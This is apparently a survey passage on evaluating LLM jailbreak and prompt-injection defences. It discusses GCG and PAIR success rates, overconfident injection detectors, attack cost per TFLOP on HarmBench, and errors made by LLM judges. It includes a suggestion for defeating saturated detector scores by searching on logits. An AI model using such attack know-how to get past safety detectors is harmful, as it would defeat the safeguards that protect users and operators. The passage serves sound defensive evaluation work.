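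Gradient masking in language model defences is still an inference from image research. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG on only one defence, and it succeeded in 96% of cases, so that defence's gradients were evidently usable. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) report a result that could suggest masking but is more likely due to a weak gradient attack. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 36% of the time, while PAIR, which uses another language model instead of gradients to rewrite the prompt, succeeded 98% of the time. However, GCG ran for only ten steps instead of its usual 500, and the model had no added defence. Evidence of masking in a defended model would require a transfer test with a full-length attack.

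Search disruption, by contrast, does seem to occur. *RAISED* (2026) tried to test its defence, also called RAISED, against PISmith, an attack that learns from its own successes. The paper reports that PISmith received no signal to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. It does not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to static attacks.

### Could recalibrating a detector help?

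PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, like most of the models in the earlier sections, so the checks for saturated scores should apply to them too.

Several studies show that attack detectors are overconfident. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Protect AI's detector and two versions of Prompt Guard 2 on five kinds of data. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but their average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was always at least 99%. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applied temperature scaling to Prompt Guard 2. For the larger version, this raised the mean attack probability assigned to missed attacks from 0.011 to 0.287. The detector still missed the same 39,119 attacks, because rescaling doesn't change decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

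Guards that reason in words before giving a verdict can be worse. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were zero or one.

No published study seems to have attacked a detector after recalibrating it, so it is unknown whether saturation has inflated any detector's robustness score. A search gets stuck on texts that the detector catches, where the attack probability is close to 1 and rounding can hide small improvements. The figures for missed attacks can't show whether this has happened, because they cover texts that have already evaded the detector.

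The effect may also be small for some detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that two fine-tuned detectors were overconfident, but the temperature it fitted to one of them was only 2.02. In 32-bit arithmetic, dividing the margin by about 2 restores a visible signal only for texts with a margin between roughly 17 and 34. Smaller margins already gave a visible signal, and scores for larger margins still round to 1.

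Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the detector's confidence score, and the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI and PromptGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard would be the most useful detector to recalibrate, because the attack's lower success rate against it could reflect real robustness, uninformative scores or both. Testing this would only require repeating the search with the logits in place of the probabilities.

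### Measuring risk against computing cost

A success rate after ten queries treats all queries as equally expensive, although one GCG step can cost far more than one attempt with a ready-made template. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot the success rate against the computation that the attack has used. They estimate the cost of running a model once as

C ≈ 2NL

where N is the number of parameters, L is the number of tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. One summary figure is the average computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%. Another, average efficiency, divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which gives the average success rate over the whole budget.

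The table shows results on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, measured in trillions of operations (TFLOPs). Tulu 3 is an open model with a published version after each training stage: SFT (imitating example answers), DPO (learning from preferences) and RLVR (reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers). SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

| Model | Templates, success in 10 queries | Templates, TFLOPs to 50% | GCG, success in 10 queries | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% |
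|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, after SFT | 50% | 52.4 | 31% | never |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 67% | 40.9 | 52% | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3, after RLVR | 90% | 25.7 | 54% | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | never |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

Attack cost is most informative where success rates are nearly equal. Success rates for the two Qwen2.5 models differ by only five points under templates, but the larger model costs almost three times as much to attack. Some of that difference arises because a larger model costs more to run, so it reflects the attacker's expense as well as the model's resistance. The SafeRL results show the risk of relying on one attack, since the extra training helped slightly against templates but made the model much more vulnerable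 to GCG.

The cost figures include the automated judge, which most attackers wouldn't need because they can read the answer themselves. At the paper's typical text lengths, the judge accounts for about 89% of the cost of a template attack on an 8-billion-parameter model. The published totals are also only about a quarter of what the formula gives for those lengths, so comparing the totals is safer than relying on their absolute values.

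None of the attacks were adaptive, and ten queries is a very small budget, but the method would work just as well with stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware, while Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers weigh cost against reward. A curve that continues to a large budget would address both arguments.

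### When the judge is wrong

For jailbreaks, all of these measurements depend on a judge, which is usually another language model. Suppose the true attack success rate is p, the judge recognises a share s of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successful, it will report a true attack success rate of 5% as 14%, and a true rate of 90% as 82%. Judge error can therefore make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is, whereas an attack that misses adversarial examples can only make it look stronger.

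When an attack stops at the first answer the judge accepts, a false success becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 63%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured these errors with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. An automated judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 (22%). On a balanced sample of 2,746 answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, had the highest success rate in one comparison before correction for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

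These results probably exaggerate how badly judges perform on ordinary answers, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged, which makes it unusually difficult. Without answers that this judge had labelled safe, the researchers couldn't measure how many real successes it missed. Their correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed, so it removes false successes but doesn't add back missed ones.

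Judges can also miss many successful attacks. In a test reported in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), researchers altered 30 harmful answers that a judge had confidently recognised, and the judge then missed 21 of them. Ordinary answers are unlikely to contain such alterations, but an attack or defence that changes how a model writes could have a similar, milder effect.

A small study by Niloy and Rahaman (2026), *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, contains errors in both directions. They first counted every answer as a successful attack unless it contained a standard refusal phrase or was very short. They then had a language model judge the content.

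| Model | Success rate, phrase rule | Success rate, content judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% |

The large gap between the two Llama models disappeared with the content judge. The phrase rule recognised refusals only if they used straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the 102 "successes" on Llama-3.1-8B were refusals with curly apostrophes. For Mistral-7B, the phrase rule gave a lower figure than the content judge. The content judge may also be inaccurate, because it counted partial answers as successes and the researchers had not yet checked it against human labels.

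Prompt-injection tests judged by a program avoid much, but not all, of this problem. In their competition, Nasr and colleagues found cases where AgentDojo's automatic check was wrong, and they had people decide the appeals.

For jailbreaks, evaluators can estimate s and f by having people label a random sample of answers, including ones that the judge called safe. They should do this separately for each defence, because a defence can change a model's style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested no defended models, but it points out that Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce incoherent text in response to unsafe requests, which may confuse a judge further. If s is well above f, the evaluator can then correct the measured rate:

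p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For a judge with s = 55% and f = 45%, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in p. With a judge this unreliable, labelling more answers by hand is a better use of time than correcting the judge's results.
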